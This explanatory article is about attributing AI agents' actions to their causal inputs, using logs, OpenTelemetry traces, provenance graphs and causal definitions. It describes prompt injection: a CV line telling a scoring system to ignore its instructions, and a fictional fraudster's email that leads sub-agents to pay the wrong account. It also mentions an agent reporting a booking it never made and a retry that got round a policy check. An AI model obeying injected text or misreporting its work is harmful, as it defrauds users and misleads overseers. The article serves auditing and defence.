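# Tracing an AI agent's action back to the instruction that caused it

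## Agents, their logs and five meanings of "caused by"

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as write, for example by sending an email, running a command or paying a bill. When an action turns out badly or somebody disputes it, people check the records of the run to find out what led to it. They tend to find several possible sources, including the user's request, emails and web pages the agent read and, in larger systems, messages from other agents. Tracing the action means establishing which of these contained the words that led to it. Whether the resulting account is good enough to hold anyone responsible depends partly on the records, and also on what the person asking means by "caused by", because the phrase covers at least five different questions.

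### How an agent runs

On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text. The software that turns it into an agent is the *harness*, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. Some people use "scaffold" to mean the same thing, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the system prompt, tool descriptions and output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. A *tool call* is a request from the model, with arguments, that the harness carries out. For example, the model writes send_email with a recipient and a body, and the harness sends the email.

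*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt made up of instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call. For a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model, so each new prompt begins with all of the previous one. The loop can repeat hundreds of times before the agent answers a single request.

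*Retrieved content* is whatever the agent reads during the task, such as a web page, a file, an email or a tool's output, as opposed to what its user told it. The *trace* is the structured log of the run, usually written by the harness. Anthropic defines it broadly as a complete record, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. But even a complete trace only records text going in and out. A booking agent may end its run by reporting that it has booked a flight even if there is no reservation in the database.

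A model's next action depends on all the text in its *context window*, the limited stretch of text it can take in at one time. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why that is a security problem. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, with no separate channels for instructions and data. In the post's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model may follow that line as if the recruiter had written it. This is called *prompt injection*.

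Harnesses label their text. Codex gives each message a role, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant. But the label is also input to the model, and David C thinks training a model to respect it only adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

If forty items were in the context window when the model requested a payment, a perfect log holds the forty items followed by the request, but it doesn't record which items mattered. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, explains that a harness can log that a step took one item as input and produced another. However detailed the logging, it can't record which input the output depended on. Somebody has to infer that, for instance by rerunning the step without a particular input or by tracking the flow of information while the agent runs.

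Wang and colleagues class the model's written reasoning as a self-report. It often names a reason for an action, but a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a stored note it never mentions. The harness may also hold only part of the reasoning in readable form. In the example Bolin prints, the reasoning appears as a short summary beside an encrypted block. Long runs lose more, because once the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of them encrypted, and the model continues from that list. The harness can keep the old text on disk, but an outsider cannot read the encrypted item that links it to the next action.

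### A constructed example

The company, the supplier and the log that follow are fictional. A bookkeeper at a furniture maker asks an agent to pay the approved invoices. This agent is an *orchestrator*, meaning that it delegates parts of the task to other agents, its *sub-agents*, each with a context window of its own. One sub-agent, the reader, collects payment details. Another, the payer, makes payments. The arrangement is a common one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a commercial product in which a lead agent starts sub-agents that search in parallel and report back. The furniture maker's log has eight entries:

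1. The bookkeeper asks the orchestrator to pay this week's approved invoices.
2. The orchestrator starts the reader and tells it to collect the payment details and pass them to the payer.
3. The orchestrator starts the payer and tells it to pay what the reader sends.
4. The reader looks up the invoice register, which lists invoice 1182 from Marlow Timber, £8,400, approved.
5. The reader opens an email, apparently from Marlow Timber, that mentions invoice 1182 for £8,400 and gives a new bank account ending 4471.
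6. The reader sends the payer one line: Marlow Timber, invoice 1182, £8,400, account ending 4471.
7. The payer calls check_balance, and the tool returns £61,300.
8. The payer calls send_payment with Marlow Timber's name, £8,400 and the account ending 4471.

A fraudster wrote the email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what an auditor has to establish about an action like this payment: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. Here it is easy to establish what happened. Responsibility is much harder because it depends on several different facts about the payment, and people switch between them without noticing.

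### Five questions about one payment

The balance check came just before the action, but knowing that is almost no help in finding the cause. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave succession out of their list of relations, because timestamps already record the order and one step following another doesn't show that the second depends on the first. The order is still worth logging because it can rule out causes. For example, an email that the reader opened after entry 8 could not have supplied the number. The order can also change how an action should be understood. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a human's approval on the second attempt. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor cannot tell a clean execution from a retry that got round the policy.

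Asking which component made each call gives a chain in which the payer called send_payment, the orchestrator started the payer, and the bookkeeper's request started the orchestrator. Logs often store this as a pointer from each operation to its parent, the operation that called it. The chain includes neither the reader nor the email, because the account number travelled in a message between two agents that had not called each other. Real chains also have gaps. In another of Nian and colleagues' scenarios, the log records one agent's call to an outside service but omits the agent that delegated the task, so only the executor can be identified.

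Even the last link, from the model's tool call to the action that runs, needs care because the harness can alter the call. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied 47,828 shell commands from production sessions. The command tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. Where it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. Judgments based on the recorded runs attributed 95.1% of the production failures to the model, although the path between the model and the program had caused more than half of them. The same mistake could occur if a harness read an account number as an integer and dropped its leading zero.

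Identifying the caller does not identify the source of the data, which has to be traced separately for each argument. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) borrows two terms from programming that describe this distinction. The payer has a *control dependency* on the orchestrator, which determines whether the payer runs, and a *data dependency* on the reader, whose output it uses. The account number came from the email through the reader's one-line message, but a flat log does not record that path. Wang and colleagues point out that such a log may contain a retrieved web page and a later email without showing whether that email's recipient or body came from the page, the user or the model.

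An investigator can try to match values instead. *TraceCompiler* (2026), a method for turning agent traces into mostly fixed workflows, sets four conditions for a match. The value must lead back to a particular field in an earlier output, the types must fit, the link must survive a check for counterexamples, and the value must have no other plausible source, such as the user's words, a constant, a default or another earlier call. If it might have another source, the link counts only as "suspected". When each agent is checked separately, the account number meets the last condition, because it enters the payer's context window only through the reader's message and the reader's only through the email. The £8,400 does not, because the register and the email both give it. That ambiguity is harmless for the amount, but with a bank account it would leave an investigator unable to tell which source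 supplied it. There is also no agreed way yet to score this kind of reconstruction. *AgentTrails* (2026), which rebuilds dependency graphs from chronological logs, reports that the field lacks benchmarks with known right answers.

In another sense, the counterfactual one, an input caused the outcome if removing it would have changed the outcome. Without the bookkeeper's request, there would be no payment. Without the email, the payment would still go out, presumably to the account on file. Without the balance check, probably nothing would change. So the request explains why the company made a payment, and the email explains the account number. Anyone who asks only for "the cause" will get one or the other, depending on whom they ask. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what triggered a step from what shaped its arguments.

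The direct way to check is a *removal test*, which reruns the agent's decision with one input removed or weakened to see whether the action changes. The log cannot contain the result of this test. It holds the reader's message, but Wang and colleagues stress that a record of a message never shows that things would have gone differently without it. Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run with identical prompts, so a single rerun in which the agent pays the old account proves little. Formal tests of cause also have to handle harder cases, such as two emails that give the same false number, where removing either one alone changes nothing.

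All four answers leave open who authorised the payment. The bookkeeper authorised the payment of approved invoices, and somebody had approved invoice 1182 for £8,400, but nobody authorised the account ending 4471. The payer's credentials let it call send_payment with any account number, so a check on credentials would have found nothing wrong. Security engineers call a component a *confused deputy* when somebody who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. David C calls language models inherently confusable deputies.

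Here too, the log may lack the information an auditor needs. Suppose the furniture maker has a rule that someone must telephone a supplier before accepting new bank details. If the log has no field for the telephone call, an auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed, however many events the log holds. Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. They remark that the result is not deep, but it still matters in practice. In a fictional case we can stipulate that nobody approved the account, but a real investigator sees only that the log contains no approval.

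### Who is asking, and what several agents change

The engineers who run the system want to know what to change, so they care most about the counterfactual and the source of the data. If the reader had taken bank details only from the supplier records, the money would have reached Marlow Timber. An incident investigator starts from the account number and works outward to the email, then to every other run in which an agent read it. Marlow Timber is waiting for its money and the furniture maker is £8,400 short, and whichever of them stands to bear the loss will care a lot about authorisation. A regulator has a further difficulty, because the company under examination also produced the evidence. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no reported protection against later changes to the log. They consider that adequate for debugging, where the same people write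 and read the log, but inadequate for audit.

A single agent would have made some of this easier, because the request, the register and the email would all have been in one prompt. With the work split up, the payer's context window holds one line from the reader and no sign that an outsider supplied part of it. Sub-agents are meant to condense information. In the research product that Anthropic describes, they search through large amounts of text and pass on the most important parts. A separate citation agent then uses the documents and the finished report to find a source for each claim. This helps people reading the report, but the agent matches claims to documents after the text is written, and a document can match a claim without being where the claim came from.

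Anthropic's engineers compare the loss of detail between agents to a game of telephone. Their remedy is to let sub-agents store their work in an outside system and give the coordinator a short reference to it. This preserves more of the content, but the message in the trace now contains only the reference, so an investigator needs the file as it stood when the next agent opened it. When agents share memory, the content that caused an action may also come from an earlier run. If the reader had saved the new account to a common supplier file, next month's run would pay the fraudster again with no email in its trace.

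David C relays a simple safeguard from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. The rule is easy to apply to one agent reading one inbox. In the invoice case, the reader opens the stranger's email and doesn't need payment rights. The payer needs those rights but never opens the email, so to apply the rule to the payer, the harness would need a record that the account number in entry 6 came from entry 5. The log contains no such record.

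## What telemetry standards record

Most production systems can keep a better record than the furniture maker's log, which was a flat list of eight entries. Agent developers have adopted *distributed tracing*, a method engineers used long before agents existed to follow single requests through dozens of separate services. It shows clearly what happened when and which component called which. It is much less useful for finding which words led to a payment, partly because the format has no place for that relation and partly because the usual settings leave the words out.

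### Following a request between services

Suppose a web shop's checkout service calls a payment service to charge a card. The checkout service first creates a trace identifier, a long random number shared by every record of this purchase. It then opens a *span*, the record of one timed operation, with its own identifier. It sends both identifiers with its call to the payment service, which opens a second span, copies the trace identifier into it and stores the checkout span's identifier as its *parent*. Both services send their finished spans, in any order, to a common store, which uses the parent identifiers to rebuild the tree of spans.

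The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard Trace Context defines a common format for these numbers, so that programs from different makers can read them, and puts them in a field named traceparent. An example request in MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* has the value 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01. The first two characters give the version of the format, the next 32 identify the trace, and the 16 after that identify the span that made the call. The last two hold flags, which here indicate that the caller may be recording the trace. The format has no place for the reason for the call. It also has no signature, so a service that receives the value has to trust whoever sent it.

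Two more fields can travel with it. The tracestate field holds data for particular tracing products, and the baggage field holds any labels the application passes on. Baggage is the only one of these fields with room for an instruction, but a guide to agent monitoring from AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, warns that baggage travels further than people expect and advises developers to keep prompts, user text and retrieved content out of it.

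A span has at most one parent. A *span link* records other connections by pointing from one span to any other, in the same trace or a different one. AAIF recommends giving each sub-agent its own trace and recording a link when its parent starts it. This keeps the orchestrator's trace short enough to serve as an index to the run. A link alone shows only that two operations are related, so the developer has to add a label to show how.

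### OpenTelemetry's names for what agents do

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes tracing libraries and *semantic conventions*, which standardize the names of operations and their attributes so that one viewer can display spans from many harnesses. In its conventions for generative AI, a chat span covers one call to a model, an execute_tool span covers one run of a tool, and an invoke_agent span covers one run of an agent. An invoke_workflow span covers several agents and steps coordinated by fixed code. A retrieval span covers a search, for example in a store of document passages. Opening an email through a tool would normally produce an execute_tool span instead, so anyone looking for retrieved content has to check both types of span.

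The later edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines two forms of the invoke_agent span. The client form is for agents that run as a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents, and the internal form is for agents that run in the same process as their caller. An earlier edition had a single form that could be set for either case. The distinction is useful to an investigator because the harness can record the model calls inside an internal agent, but may have access only to the request and reply of a remote one.

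Besides parent-child links, two identifiers connect spans. The conversation identifier groups the work of one session, even across separate traces. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, libraries should fill it in when they have it readily available, and developers who manage the conversation history themselves may add it. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires it on every span in a conversation. The tool-call identifier connects a tool's run to the model's request for it. The request appears in the model's output with an identifier, and the tool's result goes back to the model with the same one. Both messages are part of the recorded content, so if a library leaves that content out, an identifier on the execute_tool span has no match on the model's side.

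Libraries leave out the content of model calls by default. OpenTelemetry's conventions assign the requirement level "Opt-In" to the model's input and output messages, the system instructions and the tool definitions. The conventions warn that messages are likely to contain sensitive and personal information, and libraries may let users filter or truncate them. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the default telemetry has no prompt content or tool arguments, only metadata such as model names, token counts and durations. In VS Code Copilot, a coding assistant, the developer has to turn on a separate setting to capture content.

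The privacy reason is a good one, because a full record of the invoice run would copy a supplier's bank details and the company's balance into a monitoring system. AAIF's sample tool-call span shows the usual compromise. It records the tool's name, the trace, span and parent identifiers, a duration of 1,247 milliseconds and the status "ok", but replaces the arguments with a note that the client redacted them.

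Some agents don't yet produce full traces. According to the same OpenTelemetry walkthrough, Copilot emits traces, but OpenAI's Codex exports log events and metrics, and Claude Code's support for traces is in beta. Without spans, an investigator has no parent pointers to follow, just a chronological list.

### Carrying a trace to an outside tool

Many tools run outside the harness, on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP operations in version 1.39, according to a history of the conventions by the database company Greptime (2026). But a trace can continue on the server only if the request carries the identifiers.

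The Model Context Protocol (MCP) version of 28 July 2026 documents that trace context goes in a metadata field called _meta, under the fixed names traceparent, tracestate and baggage. Several libraries already worked this way. Fixed names let a trace that starts in the host application follow a tool call through the client library and the server to whatever the server calls next, and appear as a single tree (Model Context Protocol, 2026). MCP's underlying proposal is an addition to the documentation that sets the format for programs that pass trace context on, but doesn't require any program to do so. It also points to an equivalent change in the Agent Client Protocol. AAIF reports that the same version of MCP retires the protocol's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, although the old feature will keep working for at least a year.

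That version also requires a client to resend a request under a new request identifier if the connection breaks while the server is answering, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. This could complicate an investigation because, if the tool had already run, the log would hold two payment requests for one intended payment. An investigator would have to work out from the timing and the arguments that the second was a repeat, and the log may not include the arguments.

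### Are the conventions stable?

OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions appear not to have a stable release yet, although Business Tech Navigator reports that the project's working group has released a stable specification from a new repository. OpenTelemetry labelled the conventions "Development" on its own pages and, in *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, promised an updated transition plan before any stable version. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 moved the conventions to their own repository, as Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports, and the old address now holds only OpenTelemetry's notice of the change, *Moved*. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository still used the label "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

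Datadog's monthly summaries list the move in June but no stable release through October. None of the ten posts on OpenTelemetry's blog between 29 October and 16 November 2026 announces one either, although one describes how to add the conventions to new frameworks. Business Tech Navigator probably mistook the move for a release.

Version 1.37 of OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions renamed the attribute that identifies the model's provider, so a search for the new name misses older spans. OpenTelemetry also tells existing libraries to keep emitting the version they already use unless the operator asks for the latest experimental one. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the same kind of event under different attribute names at the same time.

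### The invoice run as a span tree

With OpenTelemetry's names, the furniture maker's run might look like this. Each line is a span, indentation represents a parent pointer, and the numbers refer to entries in the original log.

```
invoke_agent orchestrator (1)
├─ chat
├─ invoke_agent reader (2)
│  ├─ chat
│  ├─ execute_tool look_up_register (4)
│  ├─ chat
│  ├─ execute_tool open_email (5)
│  ├─ chat
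│  └─ execute_tool send_message (6)
└─ invoke_agent payer (3)
   ├─ chat
   ├─ execute_tool check_balance (7)
   ├─ chat
   └─ execute_tool send_payment (8)
```

The tree's timestamps give the order of events, and its parent pointers, followed upward from send_payment, give the chain of callers. The fraudster's email is on another branch. Even perfect parent pointers wouldn't connect it to the payment, because a parent has to be a caller and an email doesn't call anything.

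With the default settings, the tree also lacks the account number, the amount and the bookkeeper's request. An auditor couldn't work out from the trace, even with further analysis, whether the bookkeeper had asked the agent to pay only the approved invoices or all of them.

Switching on content capture helps a lot, because the payer's last chat span then contains the reader's one-line message and the reader's last chat span contains the email. An investigator can try to match the account number across the two spans.

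To answer the counterfactual question, the investigator needs to rerun the payer's decision without the email's account number. OpenTelemetry recommends recording some useful details for this, including the temperature setting, which controls how much the model's output varies, and the name of the model that actually answered. A faithful rerun also needs the messages, the system instructions and the definitions of the tools the model could choose from. These are all opt-in, so a default trace omits them. OpenTelemetry advises against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large.

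None of the attributes that OpenTelemetry lists for a model call records an approval, so they don't show whether anybody authorised the new account. AAIF's suggested starting schema includes an approval status for each tool call and a flag for calls that have side effects. If the harness filled in the approval status every time, an auditor could tell an unapproved payment from one whose approval nobody logged.

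Companies that want to store only some content have to decide which runs to capture it from. AAIF suggests storing metadata first and capturing raw content only for sampled runs, failures or debugging. That approach would probably miss the content of the invoice run, because every span ended normally and the payment succeeded. A rule that captured content whenever a tool moved money would have included it.

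AAIF also proposes a "context receipt", a short list of what entered the model's context, including the identifiers and versions of retrieved documents. The reader's receipt would list the email, and the company could fetch the text from its mailbox unless someone had deleted it. The payer's receipt would be less useful because the payer retrieved no documents and the list has no entry for messages from other agents.

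### Where the parent pointer breaks

The line from reader to payer is an *asynchronous message*, which the reader sends without waiting for the payer to pick it up. The payer's span already has the orchestrator as its parent and can't have a second parent. A harness could attach the sender's trace and span identifiers to each message and have the recipient add a span link. This would improve the tree by showing a connection between the two branches. But if the payer read ten messages before one model call, it would get ten links, and they wouldn't show which message supplied the account number.

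Actions are harder to trace through shared memory because the write and the later read may be in different traces. If the reader had saved the new account to the common supplier file, next month's run would have a new trace identifier, and nothing in that trace would link it to the email unless the harness had stored the writer's identifiers with the value. The conversation identifier wouldn't help either if next month's run were a new session. Wang and colleagues note that a log can show directly that one version of a value replaced another only if the memory store keeps versions; otherwise somebody has to infer it.

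Suppose instead that Marlow Timber had its own agent, and the furniture maker's reader asked it for the bank details. The request could carry a traceparent value, but Marlow Timber's system might still start a new trace, and would in any case send its spans to its own monitoring system. The furniture maker would have one client invoke_agent span, with a duration and perhaps a reply. It would need Marlow Timber's cooperation to see more, which it might not get after a dispute over £8,400. Even with cooperation, matching trace identifiers would not show that either company had recorded its spans truthfully.

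### The provenance graph

A *provenance graph* starts from the data, rather than from the calls as tracing does, and connects each item to the steps that read or produced it. It is usually built on PROV-DM, a data model that the W3C published in 2013. PROV-DM has three kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing, such as an email or a line of text. An *activity* is something that happens over time, such as a model call. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a program, so the bookkeeper is also an agent in PROV's terms. Activities use and generate entities, one entity can derive from another, and one agent can act on behalf of another.

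PROV-DM predates language-model agents. PROV-AGENT, by Souza and colleagues (2025), extends it to record prompts, model responses, decisions and tool interactions in the context of the surrounding workflow. The survey by Wang and colleagues builds on the same vocabulary. It classifies an item as evidence if its content could be compared with other content, and as an execution step if it has an actor and a time interval. A flat log often puts a tool call and its output in one record, but the graph separates them so that a later step can point to the output alone.

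Here is the payment in that form, read from top to bottom. Each item leads to the step that used it, and each step leads to what it generated. The orchestrator's instructions are left out to save space.

```
register entry      email
          \          /
       reader's model call
               |
       one-line message     balance
                  \          /
              payer's model call
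                      |
              payment arguments
                      |
                 send_payment
```

The graph now has a path from the email to the payment. An ordinary harness log contains enough to draw it, if the log records which items each model call received. The graph also excludes some items as causes, since an email opened only by an unrelated sub-agent would have no path to send_payment. But it doesn't show which of the remaining items caused the payment, because the balance and the register entry also have paths to it.

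To say more, Wang and colleagues define nine relations. Seven have roots in PROV, and they add support and contradiction, which compare the content of two items regardless of how either was made. The invoice run illustrates seven of the nine:

| Relation | In the invoice run | How an investigator can know |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The reader's model call took in the email | The harness logs it |
| Generate | That call produced the one-line message | The harness logs it |
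| Derive | The account number in the message came from the email | Comparing the two texts |
| Trigger | The message's arrival started the payer's model call | The harness logs it if it wakes the payer on each message; otherwise by a rerun |
| Depend-on | The payment's account number depended on the email | A removal test, or tracking information as it flows |
| Support | The register entry justifies paying Marlow Timber £8,400 | A person or a model judges it |
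| Contradict | The email and the supplier's existing record give different accounts | A person or a model compares them |

The other two are update, where a new version of an item replaces an old one, and invalidate, where new evidence makes an item unusable. For example, a phone call from Marlow Timber would invalidate the email. The contradiction in the table can appear in the graph only after an investigator adds the supplier's existing record, because no agent opened that record during the run.

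Wang and colleagues also want each relation labeled by its origin. *Instrumented* relations come from the harness, *inferred* ones from somebody's later judgment, and *declared* ones from the agent itself, as when it cites a source. They consider declared relations the weakest. They object to reporting a single accuracy figure for a whole graph because a high score on the instrumented relations could hide a poor one on the inferred relations that determine who was responsible.

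The scheme's most useful distinction is between what influenced an action and what supports it. The email influenced the payment, but whether it supports the payment depends on the auditor's standard. It does if any message with the right invoice number and amount is enough, but not if new bank details require a telephone call first. Wang and colleagues therefore want the threshold fixed in advance and auditors to report how often their annotators agree. A record can also support an action without having influenced it. If the reader copied £8,400 from the email, the register entry supports that amount but didn't influence it. A company could then truthfully cite the register as grounds for the amount and still be wrong about where its agent got the number.

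Wang and colleagues use the term *evidence tracing* for the part of the graph that covers support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation. If content could have flowed from an item to an action but nobody has judged whether it supports the action, this view holds only a candidate link between them. The email would have only a candidate link at the start of an audit. The view leaves out the calls and the causal relations, so two quite different runs can look the same in it, and an auditor can't use it to reconstruct what the agents did.

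Wang and colleagues would keep logging at the level of steps, because finer logging would reveal neither dependencies nor support. They would spend the budget on the ability to replay decisions and on a protocol for annotators. That seems right, but step-level logs are a good basis for replay only if they include the content, so a company on the default telemetry settings has to change those settings first.

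### How much work the survey covers

The survey's 71 works are 51 peer-reviewed papers, 17 preprints, and 3 standards or specifications. Twenty-four date from 2026. Wang and colleagues started from 15 works and followed citations in both directions until they found nothing new that met their criteria.

The review reports three gaps. Few of the systems it covers combine fine-grained provenance with several uses for it, such as checking claims, enforcing safety rules and auditing. No benchmark in its catalogue tests the complete chain from source to action. The reviewed works also report little protection of traces against later changes. The finding about benchmarks is better supported than the one about systems, because it comes from applying a fixed rule to a published catalogue, while the table behind the systems finding lists only each system's main use.

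Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is selective, so a system's absence from it does not show that no such system exists. No second person independently checked their coding, and they give no figures for agreement. The preprints cluster in runtime enforcement, the auditing of information flow, and observability (the monitoring of running systems). Wang and colleagues also find the sharpest gaps in these areas, and they advise readers to discount conclusions there more heavily. The survey includes far fewer works on communication between agents than on tools or memory, so it is least informative about the message that carried the account number from the reader to the payer.

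## What can be proved about causes and about logs

Two of the five questions about the invoice payment can be stated exactly in mathematics: whether the money would have gone to the same account without the email, and whether anybody had authorised the payment. The theory behind the first comes from philosophy and statistics and is older than language-model agents, while the second relies on a theory from 2026 that is short enough to check by hand. An auditor with good logs can sometimes prove that a payment broke a rule, but even a perfect log of one run can't prove which text led to the payment.

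### The but-for test when a model samples its actions

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) starts from the *but-for test* that lawyers use, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. The test is about particular events, such as a specific payment, not whether emails lead to payments in general.

Because an agent can act differently on identical prompts, the but-for test becomes a difference between two probabilities:

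```
effect of input i = P(action | all inputs) − P(action | all inputs except i)
```

Suppose the furniture maker reruns its agents many times, and they pay the account ending 4471 in 96% of runs with the email and never without it. The email's effect is 0.96. If the agents also pay that account in 96% of runs without the balance check, the check's effect is 0. Without the bookkeeper's request, the agents make no payments, so the request's effect is also 0.96. The effects add up to 1.92, so they can't be shares of responsibility.

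"All inputs except i" also needs a precise definition. The investigator could delete the email, replace it with one that gives no bank details, or replace the false account number with the true one, and would be answering a slightly different question each time. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, redraws a step's action from the same model rather than deleting the step, because deletion puts the agent in a situation outside its normal operation.

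### When two instructions overlap

The but-for test gives misleading results when either of two inputs is enough to cause an action. Suppose the inbox holds two emails with the same false account number, and the agent pays that account with probability 1 if it reads either one. Removing either email alone leaves the probability at 1, so each email's effect is 1 − 1 = 0. An investigator who took these scores at face value would conclude that neither email caused the payment.

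Now suppose the agent pays the new account only if it reads both an email with its number and a message saying that the finance department has accepted the change. Removing either one prevents the payment, so each scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the scores add up to 2 for a single payment.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, divide the credit for an action among its inputs. The investigator starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time and notes how much each raises the probability of the action. An input's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. Two inputs can be added in two orders. If either email suffices, whichever is added first raises the probability from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. If the agent needs both texts, whichever is added second raises the probability from 0 to 1, so each again gets 1/2.

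| | Remove one | Remove both | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either text suffices | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The agent needs both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide credit between the steps of an agent's run. It tests the method on a synthetic model in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The method gave these steps 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step about 0. The credits sum to 0.909, close to the exact answer of 0.91. The total is less than 1 because some fresh runs go wrong by chance.

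The shares are the same in both rows of the table, so they don't show whether blocking one text is enough to prevent the next payment. An engineer who needs to know this has to look at the removal columns. Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Forty items in a context window have about a trillion possible subsets, so in practice investigators sample some of the orders.

The shares also don't measure blame. In the invoice run, the agents needed both the bookkeeper's request and the fraudster's email, so each gets 0.48, even though the bookkeeper did nothing wrong.

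### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles overlapping causes better, and Halpern's 2015 paper simplifies it. The definition describes a situation with variables and with equations that determine each variable from the others. In the 2015 version, a set of facts caused an outcome if:

1. The facts and the outcome both happened.
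2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while the investigator holds some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions.

If either email is enough to trigger the action, neither is a cause by itself. The two together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one part of a cause. If the agent needs both emails, each is a cause by itself. The definition therefore distinguishes the two rows of the table, while Shapley shares do not.

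The second condition deals with *pre-emption*, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes as a case where either of two routes might have been enough, but only one operated and the other was prevented. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whatever we hold fixed.

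The same thing could happen with invoices. Suppose the reader stops at the first email that gives bank details, leaving unopened a second email with the same false number. Removing the first email would not change the result, because the reader would then open the second. But if we hold fixed that the reader never opened the second email, the first is a cause and the second is not.

This works only if the model of the situation has a variable for which email the reader opened. Without it, the two emails are interchangeable again. The log helps here, since harnesses usually record tool calls. But if both emails were in one prompt, the log has no event that shows which one the model used, and the investigator can only say that each was part of a cause.

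Halpern acknowledges that the definition depends on the chosen variables, and he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. In one of his examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If 80 kilograms would have been enough to kill them, the 2015 definition makes only A a cause. He says that B would typically count as a contributor in law too.

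*Program Actions as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) defines causes specifically for logs of interacting programs. The first step is to find a minimal part of the log that reproduces the violation when its actions run in the same order without the rest. The second is to set aside actions that only let other programs continue. In the paper's example, a user accepts a server's key if at least two of three notaries vouch for it, and all three vouch for a fraudulent key. The analysis finds three independent causes, each leaving out a different notary.

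Datta and colleagues also distinguish breaking a rule from causing harm. They cite the film *Flight*, in which a pilot flies after drinking and taking cocaine, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff hadn't replaced a part. Likewise, an agent that ignored an instruction during a run didn't necessarily cause the bad payment.

### What a single run leaves open

All of these definitions depend on what would have happened if events had gone differently. Halpern's forest fire example shows why a log doesn't contain this information. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. In one version either the lightning or the match would have been enough, and in the other the fire needed both. A log of the day has the same entries in both versions, so nobody can tell from the log alone which one happened.

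Datta and colleagues avoid this problem because they know their programs' code, which has no branches. Nobody can read a language model's code and work out what it would have done otherwise. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that someone who labels a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want investigators to save the agent's state partway through a run, change only the history it sees and run it again from that point.

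Even unlimited reruns may not settle whether an instruction caused the action in one particular run. Suppose the agents pay the false account in 80 of 100 runs with the email and in 30 of 100 without it, because they sometimes find the number elsewhere. If the 30 are all among the 80, the email was necessary in 50 of the 80. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, they share only 10 runs, and the email was necessary in 70 of the 80. The probability that the actual payment depended on the email is therefore between 62.5% and 87.5%, and more reruns wouldn't narrow that range. It follows from the general bounds that Tian and Pearl (2013) derived in *Probabilities of Causation*. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) restates their formula.

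An investigator could try to narrow it by reusing the original run's random draws. Mahale illustrates the gain with a synthetic chain of four steps, each with the value 0 or 1. The second step retrieves a value, and the fourth copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of those two steps. The first and third steps do nothing. In the run he examines, the outcome is 1.

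If later steps use fresh randomness, redrawing the useless first step also redraws the retrieval after it, and the expected outcome falls to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval itself has the same effect, so the useless step and the decisive one get the same score. If the investigator reuses the original draws for later steps, the useless step scores 0 and the retrieval still scores −0.5.

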